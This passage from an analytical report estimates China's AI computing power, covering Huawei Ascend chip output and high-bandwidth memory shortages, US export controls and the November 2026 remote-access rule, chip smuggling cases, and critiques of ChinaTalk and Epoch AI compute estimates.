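| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM stockpiled by 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 |

Epoch AI estimates how many more 910Cs Huawei can make from its remaining stock of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of HBM before US controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. By the end of 2025, Huawei had made about 300,000 older chips with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. Those chips contain 6.1 million stacks, and making them would have used 7.6 million if a fifth were lost in packaging. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 350,000 more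 910Cs, of which 280,000 would survive packaging. Huawei also used smuggled memory in 2025, which left enough of the stockpile for another 150,000.

Each Ascend 950 equals about half an H100e, so 1.07 million of them provide about 540,000 H100e. The 430,000 910Cs provide the other 340,000, or about 0.8 each. The older 910C has a higher H100e value partly because its dies are larger.

Huawei's total is therefore about 880,000 H100e. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips worth about 23 million H100e, so Huawei's output is a quarter of Nvidia's by number of chips but less than 4 percent by computing power. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges that most favor Huawei, its output reaches only 6 percent of Nvidia's computing power.

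Some of the inputs are weak. The 750,000 figure is a reported Huawei sales plan, and Epoch AI calls its own smuggling estimate highly speculative. IDC counted 572,000 Huawei chips in the first half, so Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half to reach 1.5 million.

The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are doubtful too. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late November, and that Huawei ships HBM under its own name without identifying the manufacturer. Excluding these chips would reduce Huawei's output to 1.26 million units, or about 760,000 H100e. This would barely change the comparison with Nvidia, though it would matter to Huawei's customers.

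### Why memory comes first

A model reads a user's whole request at once, so the chip does a lot of arithmetic with each number it fetches from memory. The model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the model's parameters again for each step, so memory speed limits how fast the model can answer. Huawei therefore put slower memory in the 950PR, which it designed for reading requests, and reserves its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the 950DT, which it designed for writing answers and for training.

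CXMT makes plenty of ordinary memory. Entrepreneur Zhu Yiming and the city of Hefei founded it in 2016. It built its technology on patents and documents from Qimonda, a bankrupt German manufacturer. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) describes how funds from the city and other state bodies supported the company through almost a decade of losses. Wang, Xie and Patel expect CXMT to process about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, close to Micron's 385,000, but only about 30,000 of them for high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

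HBM is difficult because the manufacturer has to stack eight or more thin memory dies without cracking or warping them. Wang and colleagues estimate that 35 percent of CXMT's memory dies for HBM work and that 70 percent of those survive stacking and packaging:

0.35 × 0.70 ≈ 0.25

So three-quarters of the output is lost. A wafer of ordinary memory gives CXMT more than three times as many usable bits as a wafer of HBM, and currently earns more per bit. The company's operating margin reached about 70 percent in the first quarter of 2026, almost entirely from ordinary memory, and its share prospectus doesn't mention HBM. Its commercial interests therefore conflict with the needs of China's chip designers. But state investors hold well over 30 percent of CXMT, and Wang and colleagues expect the government to push it towards HBM.

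The HBM shortage is already severe. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) describes a report from The Information that Huawei has asked some customers to find their own HBM for its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT. A Shenzhen broker said the price of a unit of HBM3E, a recent type, had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. At that price, the four stacks in a 950DT would cost about $16,000, more than two-fifths of the card's price.

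Epoch AI separates the effects of memory and chip performance by comparing Nvidia with a Huawei that has only Chinese HBM. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. In 2028 the estimates are 11 and 9:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Memory explains most of the gap in 2026, but by 2028 memory and chip performance contribute almost equally. After that, chip performance becomes the bigger problem if Chinese memory production keeps growing. SMIC's next process should increase transistor density by only about 20 percent, so Huawei has to gain most of its speed from larger dies or more dies in each package. Both make manufacturing failures more expensive. Huawei also plans to stack layers of circuits, but not in an Ascend chip until 2030, whereas Nvidia is expected to start in 2028.

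### What forecasters expected in 2025

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei would ship 805,000 chips in 2025 but only about 300,000 in 2026 unless it obtained more foreign memory. IDC later counted 812,000 chips shipped in 2025.

They argued that SMIC no longer limited Huawei's chip production. Huawei had previously relied on more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, obtained in breach of US export controls, but by the end of 2025 SMIC would be able to make enough dies. With unlimited memory, Huawei could have made more than five million 910Cs in 2026. But CXMT would produce only about two million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips.

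Patel and colleagues' forecast for chips with Chinese HBM is close to Epoch AI's 240,000. The total forecasts differ by more than a million units, mainly because Huawei designed the 950PR to work without HBM. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. They also expected the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI expects it to last into 2026. They correctly identified HBM as the bottleneck but underestimated how far Huawei could work around it.

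SMIC's capacity may still limit how many chips Huawei's competitors can make. Cambricon wanted to more than triple its output to about 500,000 chips in 2026, but TrendForce warned that competition for SMIC's N+2 capacity could prevent this. Analysts disagree about whether SMIC or memory is the bottleneck, but the answer may differ by company.

### Trained on Chinese chips, or only run on them?

Running a finished model on Chinese chips is now common. Training a model on them is harder because thousands of chips must exchange results constantly for weeks, and a fault in one can stop all of them. CANN, Huawei's software for programming its chips, is also much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA.

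| Model | Trained on Chinese chips? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Pangu Ultra MoE, 2025 | Yes, on about 6,000 Ascends | Technical paper by Huawei |
| iFlytek Spark X1, 2025 | Yes | Company statement |
| Z.ai GLM-Image, January 2026 | Yes, on Ascends | Company statement |
| DeepSeek R2, never released | DeepSeek tried and failed | Press reports |
| DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | Unclear, but it runs on Ascends | Statements about running the model |
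| Moonshot K2 and MiniMax-M1, 2025 | No, on Nvidia H800s | Developers' papers |

Huawei's evidence is the most detailed. One paper describes training Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 Ascend chips. Another describes Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion parameters, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3. The papers explain the engineering at length, which makes them credible, though Huawei has a commercial interest in promoting its chips. In July 2025, an anonymous group alleged that a different Pangu model reused parameters from Alibaba's Qwen, which Huawei denied. The allegation matters because a developer that starts from someone else's parameters has done much less training on its own chips.

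GLM-Image shows that Ascend chips can handle a complete training run, but not that they can handle one at the frontier, because it only generates images and is far smaller than Z.ai's main language models.

According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, but they could not complete a single training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. DeepSeek later worked with Huawei so that V4 would run well on Ascend chips at release. Headlines about V4 "on Huawei chips" refer to this work and don't show which chips DeepSeek used to train the model.

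Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Nvidia chips still dominated frontier training in July 2026. This may change as the 950DT becomes available. To prove it has trained a frontier model on Chinese chips, a developer could publish the number and type of chips, how long they ran and how often they failed.

### What if Huawei, SMIC or CXMT disappeared?

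Losing SMIC would do the most damage over two years. Huawei and four other Chinese designers supplied 47 percent of the AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, and most of them depend on SMIC. Chips already in packaging would keep deliveries going for a few months. After that, designers would have only the Huawei-linked factories, whose output outsiders cannot measure. Frontier training would continue because it relies mainly on Nvidia chips, but companies would have to use more of those chips to serve customers.

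The effect of losing CXMT depends more on the time frame. Over six months, China would lose the HBM for at most 240,000 Huawei chips a year, and Huawei could look abroad for slower memory, which is scarce but not covered by the US ban on HBM. Over two years, the foreign stockpile would run out, and every Chinese chip designer would lose its main legal source of HBM. XMC makes only about a tenth as much as CXMT. Over five years, XMC and other Chinese memory makers might replace CXMT's output, especially if they could hire its engineers.

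Huawei's chip designs are easier to replace than SMIC's factories. If Huawei stopped designing its Ascend chips, Cambricon, T-Head and other designers, whose chips made up half of Chinese shipments in 2025, could use its share of SMIC's wafers and CXMT's memory. The switch might take about a year, because these companies would have to expand production and customers would have to rewrite their software. Losing Huawei's work on factories and tools as well could be much worse, because that work is also the most likely replacement for SMIC. Without both companies, China would have almost no way to make advanced AI chips.

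### Could China catch up sooner?

Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Bernstein is far more optimistic about supply, and expects Chinese companies to meet 55 percent of domestic demand for AI chips in 2027 and more than all of it in 2028, according to Forkast. Aigazine reports that Bernstein forecasts $91 billion of Chinese production in 2028, against $88 billion of demand.

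These forecasts may be compatible. Chinese companies could buy only Chinese chips and still have much less computing power than American companies. Production measured in dollars also rises when memory shortages make chips more expensive.

Still, Epoch AI may be too pessimistic. Forecasters underestimated Huawei once before, when it built the 950PR without HBM. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC is trying to increase its most advanced production fivefold within two years, to 100,000 wafers a month. *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Huawei is also designing its own HBM, with twice as many data connections as the current standard, and will present the design in February 2027.

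CXMT could increase China's HBM supply fastest. If the government persuaded it to move another tenth of its wafers from ordinary memory to HBM, it would more than double its HBM wafer output without building a new factory. CXMT would need more stacking equipment and would give up very profitable sales, but the government might accept that if it puts AI first.

Huawei's next Ascend chip, the 960DT, is due in early 2027 and should have 288 gigabytes of memory and 2.4 times the memory speed of the 950, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). According to the report Stan describes, Huawei has told customers that the memory will come largely from Samsung and SK Hynix, which US rules bar from selling it to China. A shortage of memory could therefore make the chip scarce even if it is ready on time.

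In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, China makes 18 times as many high-bandwidth memory (HBM) wafers in 2030 as at the end of 2026, and Huawei's 2030 chip output equals 12 to 18 million Nvidia H100s in computing power. That is less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but at least 13 times Huawei's output in 2026. Chinese laboratories could train much larger models with that much computing power, even if their American competitors had several times more.

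## Who provides data centres, foreign chips and computing abroad?

Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and ByteDance run the main clouds that rent out AI chips inside China. China can't legally import the best American chips, so Chinese developers also rent them in data centres abroad, especially in Malaysia. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 threatens their access to these chips. People familiar with Moonshot's plans say that losing this access completely could double the time between the company's major models.

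### Clouds and buildings inside China

A cloud provider owns chips and sells time on them. A data centre operator such as GDS or VNET supplies the building, electricity and cooling, and its tenants bring their own machines. A laboratory may therefore rent chips from a cloud provider that rents space from a data centre operator.

| Company | What it mainly rents out | Known links to frontier developers |
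|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud | Nvidia chips and Alibaba's own | Runs Qwen; Moonshot reportedly received cloud credit in 2024 |
| Huawei Cloud | Huawei's Ascend chips | Runs Huawei's Pangu models and offers DeepSeek's |
| Tencent Cloud | Mostly Nvidia chips | Runs Tencent's Hy models |
| Volcano Engine (ByteDance) | Mostly Nvidia chips | Runs the Doubao models |
| China Telecom, China Mobile, China Unicom | Computing power, space and network lines | Train models of their own, none near the frontier |
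| GDS, VNET | Space, power and cooling | Lease mainly to cloud and internet companies |

AI laboratories and cloud providers rarely publish their contracts, so outsiders learn about them mostly from the documents companies issue when they sell shares. According to its prospectus, Z.ai spent about 70 percent of its research money on computing services in 2024, so it was renting most of its compute. DeepSeek has its own chips. Little is known about which clouds MiniMax and StepFun use.

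The listed companies GDS and VNET regularly report their capacity and how much of it is in use, but they usually don't name the tenant at each site. Chindata's filings showed that more than four-fifths of its 2021 revenue came from ByteDance. These disclosures stopped after Chindata left the stock market in 2023.

The three state telecoms companies have national networks and many data centres. China Telecom said in 2024 that it had trained a trillion-parameter model entirely on Chinese chips. State companies are the least able to ignore official guidance to buy Chinese chips, so they are probably more useful for running models than for frontier training.

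If GDS or VNET closed, tenants could move their machines to another building. The move might take months, but it would do less damage than losing a cloud provider's chips.

### Four years of chip rules

The United States first restricted AI chip exports to the whole of China in October 2022. Nvidia responded to each round of rules by designing a chip that just met them, and Washington then tightened the rules.

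| From | US decision | Best Nvidia AI chip China could legally import |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence for fast chips with fast links to other chips | H800 |
| November 2023 | Licence for fast chips, whatever their links | H20 |
| April 2025 | Licence for the H20 | L20 |
| July 2025 | Promise to grant H20 licences | H20, with a licence |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | H200, with a licence |

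The H800 calculated as fast as the H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes the 2023 rules as an effort to close loopholes in the 2022 rules. The later H20 performs about 15 percent as many operations per second as an H100, but its fast memory makes it useful for running finished models.

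Washington also restricted what China needs to make its own chips. In December 2024, the Commerce Department banned sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. It also extended its controls to more foreign-made products, as Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) explains. A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set out a licensing system for chips worldwide. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework.

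On 8 December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China if the US government received 25 percent. The law firm Pillsbury gives the limits in the rule that followed in January. A chip's total processing performance (TPP) must be below 21,000, and it must read less than 6,500 gigabytes per second from memory. TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with:

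TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 or H200 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 36,000, so the policy excludes it.

The rule, published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, requires exporters seeking an H200 licence to certify that America has enough of the chips and that making more for China won't take factory capacity from American customers. The buyer must have adequate security, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

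The Chinese government can also block foreign chips. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and two months later it reportedly told large companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip. In January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials were blocking Nvidia's H200.

China later approved H200 purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The US House Select Committee on the CCP, which favours tighter controls, reported that more than 400,000 chips could reach leading Chinese companies as a result. In July 2026, the US government also cleared sales to the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, though *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200* (Ferreira, 2026) noted that Beijing still had the final say.

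The two policies are reasonably compatible from Beijing's point of view. Using Chinese chips for simpler work guarantees customers for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, while a limited number of H200s helps the best laboratories keep up. Wei Shaojun, a vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, said, "The purpose of importing is to catch up better."

### Two smuggling cases

Some restricted chips reach China illegally. In August 2025, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals with exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips without a licence through their company, ALX Solutions. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, the case involves at least 21 shipments through Singapore and Malaysia. Companies in Hong Kong and mainland China allegedly paid for the chips, although the paperwork named other customers.

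These are allegations, but Hao Global, a Texas company, pleaded guilty in a separate case. It and its owner admitted their part in exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. The Justice Department announced the plea on 8 December 2025, the same day Trump promised to allow H200 sales.

Court cases are good evidence that smuggling happens, because prosecutors have to document particular shipments and payments. But they reveal little about who benefits, and neither announcement named a frontier laboratory as the final user.

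Journalists have also found restricted chips inside China. Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that two Chinese companies installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to the businesswoman Alice Huang. Huang founded Megaspeed, the main company in the best-documented case of remote access. Her link to the data centre does not prove that Megaspeed supplied the chips.

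### Who owns, operates and uses a cluster abroad?

Renting foreign chips was generally legal until November 2026. The Commerce Department concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

One company may own the building that houses a cluster, or group of connected chips, while another owns the chips, a third keeps them running and a fourth trains models on them. Export records usually list the buyer or the operator, so an analyst has to identify the laboratory using the chips some other way.

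The House Select Committee on the CCP cites press reports that the company Aolani Cloud was deploying a cluster of about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia for ByteDance, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. By TPP, that equals about 82,000 H100 chips. Aolani had owned only about $100 million in hardware before the deal. The new order was about 25 times as large, so a much larger customer had probably promised to pay for it.

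Megaspeed grew quickly after Huang founded it in 2023. Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Reporters connected it to Alibaba in stages, using different kinds of evidence.

*Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) uses company accounts to trace a link from Alibaba to Megaspeed through subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia. Megaspeed's 2024 financial statements list seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets. A reporter who visited its Singapore office in October 2025 saw no sign of activity. This is weak evidence, since a company can run machines remotely, but it is a good reason to ask who else is behind Megaspeed's chip purchases.

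The New York Times then reported that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, according to Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. The Malaysian group YTL owns the site. YTL Power denied helping China obtain Nvidia chips and said it complied with Malaysian law and US trade controls (SoyaCincau's *YTL Power denies helping China obtain Nvidia GPUs* (2026)). The denial doesn't necessarily contradict the newspaper's report, because renting the chips to Alibaba could have been legal.

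Reuters obtained internal records of about $13.3 billion in Megaspeed deals from 2024 and 2025. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) reports that Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore unit, appears often in the records. Apex paid billions of dollars in refundable deposits and signed agreements for Blackwell systems and for computing capacity until 2028. Such deposits help finance the chips even if the customer never owns them.

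The $13.3 billion combines contracts, deposits and loans, so it may count some of the same money more than once and does not measure what Alibaba spent. About $300 million of it comes from agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries. The records are private, so other analysts have to rely on Reuters for the size of the deals, though they can check the ownership trail.

A data centre's location alone would have been a poor clue to its use. Alibaba Cloud opened two data centres of its own in Johor in June 2026 (Computer Weekly, *Alibaba Cloud opens Johor cloud region*, 2026), and such sites can serve ordinary business customers in the region. The practice is also not limited to Malaysia. In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that Tencent was using Blackwell chips in Japan through Datasection, a local company.

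In late November 2026, the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its Entity List over concerns that advanced chips were going to China (Shilov, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, 2026). Malaysia began preparing a warning for its data centres. On 3 December, *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (Malaysiakini, 2026) reported that DayOne, a large operator that began as the international arm of GDS, had cut ties with Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit.

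### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), controls remote access by requiring a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips. The requirement applies when the supplier knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. Renting through Singapore makes no difference for Apex, because its parent is Alibaba.

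The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts providing that much computing power to a Chinese company later, its owner or operator needs a licence. The US government will decide each application individually, so the rule is not a complete ban.

Under a separate requirement, suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which Washington considers likely routes for diverting chips. The requirement applies whoever the final user is, except that American companies are exempt if the supplier meets reporting requirements.

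Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as a combined TPP of more than 12 million, either in one data centre or across several that work as a unit. For H100 chips, this means:

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

*GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) similarly puts the limit at about 750 H100s or 330 B200s. ByteDance's reported Malaysian cluster is more than a hundred times that limit.

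A cluster just below the limit would need almost nine months to train GLM-5, not counting experiments or failed runs. The threshold therefore makes it very hard to pre-train a frontier model abroad, but it still allows some valuable post-training. For example, MiniMax trained M1's reasoning with reinforcement learning on 512 H800s, which have a combined TPP of about 8.1 million.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that users see. The exemption matters to ByteDance and Alibaba, whose main businesses depend on these systems. It will also make the rule harder to enforce, because chips used to recommend videos can also be used to train language models.

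Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one after that date risk "future export restrictions". The law firm Morrison Foerster says the rule includes a 30-day exception for some chips already in transit, and that the public can comment on it until 19 January.

Nanos, Patel and Sherman point out in *No Red Flags* (2026) that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, since no chip leaves the country. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control this remote access. The House of Representatives had passed the bill by mid-November, when Chinese companies were rushing to secure foreign computing power before access could be restricted (International Business Times' *Chinese AI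 Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026)).

The rule already seems to be affecting suppliers. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused loans. Nanos and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the chip trade, but other reporters can check these commercial reactions.

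### What would losing foreign compute cost?

The November rule could take foreign compute away from many Chinese developers at about the same time. It may therefore provide a real removal test, whereas most such tests are thought experiments. On 26 November, Reuters reported early signs of what might follow, in an article that The Business Times carried as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

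People familiar with the matter said that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects this to become 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, so K4 would normally be due around January 2027 and might instead arrive in the middle of the year. If the pace really halves, the cost to Moonshot over the next 12 months is

12 − 12 × (6 / 12) = 6 months of progress

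Other evidence supports the claim that Moonshot depends on foreign chips. Cornelißen cites a report by The Information that overseas Nvidia chips were crucial to K3's development. Chen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* that in July Moonshot was seeking more Blackwell chips for K4, which it planned to make much larger. Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that Moonshot was so short of compute that month that it stopped accepting new K3 subscribers.

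Z.ai's delay is weaker evidence about compute. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November. The chip rule had been in force for only a week when Reuters reported the delay, and one source attributed the delay partly to American companies' defences against distillation. Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the source said the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Only this possible further delay counts towards the removal test.

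All these figures come from unnamed sources, and the most important ones are forecasts. Someone at a Chinese laboratory might exaggerate the damage to persuade Beijing to allow more H200 imports, while Moonshot has a reason to reassure investors because it plans to sell shares.

Moonshot's forecast also assumes that it will lose all its foreign compute, which the rule may not cause. Some data centres may get licences, others can keep serving Chinese customers below the threshold, and existing services have until February. I therefore expect Moonshot to lose less than six months over the next year.

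China as a whole might lose even less, because not every developer relies on foreign chips as much as Moonshot does. But Moonshot's rivals can't make up for its losses as easily as they could if Moonshot alone closed, because the rule covers every company headquartered in China. Those that lose chips in Malaysia will compete for the same scarce chips at home.

The H200 is the most obvious substitute. It has the same TPP as an H100, so 400,000 H200s would provide almost five times as much computing power as ByteDance's reported cluster in Malaysia. Chinese cloud companies could rent some to laboratories. But both governments have to keep approving the sales, and Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance may want most of the chips for themselves.

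K4's release date will be the first useful check on the forecast. If Moonshot releases it in January or February, the company either had enough chips in China or finished most of the training before it lost access to chips abroad. A release in mid-2027 would fit the forecast, although a much larger model might have taken longer anyway.

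## How much computing power do Chinese developers have?

In early 2026, Chinese developers probably had access to computing power equivalent to about 2.8 million H100 chips. By October, that may have risen to 4.6 million. Both estimates are rough and could be off by a million or more. Over a third of the earlier total came from chips rented abroad, and the November rule now threatens that access.

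### Counting chips and counting work

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk in April 2026, estimates the country's computing power in two ways. For the supply-side count, Aqib Zakaria added up the chips that China has bought, smuggled, made and rented. For the demand-side count, Nick Corvino started with the models that Chinese companies train and run, estimated how much computation this takes, and worked back to a number of chips.

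Both counts use H100e. Zakaria's includes 1,495,352 of Nvidia's H20 chips, at about 0.15 H100e each:

1,495,352 × 0.15 ≈ 224,000 H100e

This is a reasonable measure of what the H20s can add to training, but it understates their value for running finished models, where memory speed matters more. The H20 reads 4 terabytes per second from memory, compared with 3.35 for the H100. Measured by memory speed, the same H20s would equal almost 1.8 million H100s, eight times the usual figure.

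Growth rates also depend on the measure used. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on an index that includes memory and the links between chips. Capacity grew 2.6-fold when measured only by operations per second.

### The supply-side sum

| Source of compute | H100e | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
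| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Zakaria is most confident about legal imports, because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts. H20s make up three-quarters of the imported chips but less than half of their computing power, measured in H100 equivalents. The much faster H800 accounts for 6 percent of the chips and a quarter of the computing power.

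Huawei's 1.25 million Ascend chips provide about 701,000 H100 equivalents, more than three-quarters of the computing power from Chinese-made chips. These figures are based on advertised speeds, which Zakaria doubts the chips reach. The total also counts every chip as still working, and excludes chips from the smallest Chinese designers and the H200s that Chinese companies had ordered but not received.

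Zakaria used a Monte Carlo simulation to estimate smuggled and rented chips. In this method, the analyst gives each uncertain input a range of values and decides how likely each value is. A computer then picks a value for every input at random, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. As an invented example, suppose investigators have traced 200,000 smuggled H100e and detect between 10 and 80 percent of all smuggling. The total is 400,000 if the computer picks 50 percent and a million if it picks 20 percent.

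ChinaTalk ran its simulation 200,000 times. The median is the middle result, and the 90 percent range leaves out the lowest and highest 5 percent. More runs make the result steadier but not more accurate, because it still depends on the ranges the analyst chose. Zakaria's median for smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips.

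ChinaTalk's range for the total is probably too wide. Its ends match the sums of the four estimates' lowest and highest values, but it is unlikely that all four estimates are far too low or that all four are far too high. If their errors are unrelated, the 90 percent range for the total is roughly 2.2 to 4 million H100e.

### Working back from demand

Corvino's companion article for ChinaTalk estimates that serving all of China's AI users takes 237,000 H100e running continuously. Business customers account for about 50,000 of these, and some 300 million casual chatbot users for only about 1,000. Since the chips that serve users are busy about 55 percent of the time, China needs more of them:

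237,000 / 0.55 ≈ 431,000 H100e

For training, Corvino started from the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3 and raised the figure by half, because he suspects Chinese laboratories of understating their compute. He then estimated how many such runs, experiments and failures all Chinese developers have in a year, and arrived at 298 million H100e-hours. A training chip that works four months a year at 80 percent use provides 2,336 hours:

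298,000,000 / 2,336 ≈ 128,000 H100e

Together, these make about 558,000 H100e. Finally, Corvino assumed that only 20 percent of all the chips China has acquired are in use at any moment, because others are in transit, awaiting installation or in reserve:

558,000 / 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

The last step, dividing by 0.20, affects the result most. Using 30 percent instead would give 1.9 million chips, and using 10 percent would give 5.6 million. The calculation also seems to count idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes chips that sit idle between requests or training runs, but the 20 percent is supposed to account for all idle chips. Counting only the chips at work gives 237,000 for users and an average of 34,000 for training. Dividing their sum by 0.20 gives about 1.4 million, half of Corvino's result.

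His figure for use may err in the other direction. One ChinaTalk reader pointed out that under Corvino's assumption that one H100e processes 0.8 million tokens an hour, the official count of 140 trillion tokens a day would imply 7.3 million H100e. More likely, the assumed rate is too low for many of those tokens, since chips process a request much faster than they generate an answer.

The two analysts didn't share their results until both had finished, so neither adjusted his figure to match the other's. But they work for the same publication, and Corvino took his rates of use largely from conversations and common opinion. He acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out. The ranges are so wide that the close match is mostly luck. *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, published later by ChinaTalk, gives the result as 2.5 to 2.8 million, a range that implies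 far more certainty than either calculation allows.

### Five percent or fourteen?

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's total is about 14 percent of the same world stock of roughly 20 million H100e. The two are compatible, because Epoch AI counts only chips that Nvidia, AMD and Huawei sold to Chinese customers. Adding ChinaTalk's other categories one at a time accounts for most of the difference:

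| What the count includes | H100e | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei chips | 1,163,000 | 5.8% |
| + other Chinese designers | 1,367,000 | 6.8% |
| + smuggled chips | 1,819,000 | 9.1% |
| + chips rented abroad | 2,845,000 | 14.2% |

The first row is slightly higher than Epoch AI's figure, partly because ChinaTalk includes Nvidia A100s sold in 2020 and 2021, while the Nvidia data in Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* start in 2022.

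Epoch AI published a different count in October, based on customs records and Chinese production. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States. China has 18 percent of the chips, according to the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026). The average AI chip in China therefore has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere:

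(10 / 18) / (90 / 82) ≈ 0.5

This count is based on where chips go, so it excludes any that ByteDance rents in Malaysia. It is unclear how many smuggled chips the count includes, because only some smugglers declare their servers to customs.

China had 1.59 million petaflops of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to a speech on the website of the National Data Administration, a government agency. A reader cited the speech in a comment on ChinaTalk's article. One petaflop is a quadrillion operations per second, about what an H100 performs on 16-bit numbers. The total is therefore about 1.6 million H100e if the agency counted 16-bit operations, close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside the country, but only 0.8 million if it counted 8-bit operations.

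### How many chips do smugglers bring in?

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made the first detailed estimate, for CNAS, by multiplying the number of Chinese vendors of banned chips by the number each sold. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) compares their figures for 2024, and ChinaTalk's for 2025, with its own:

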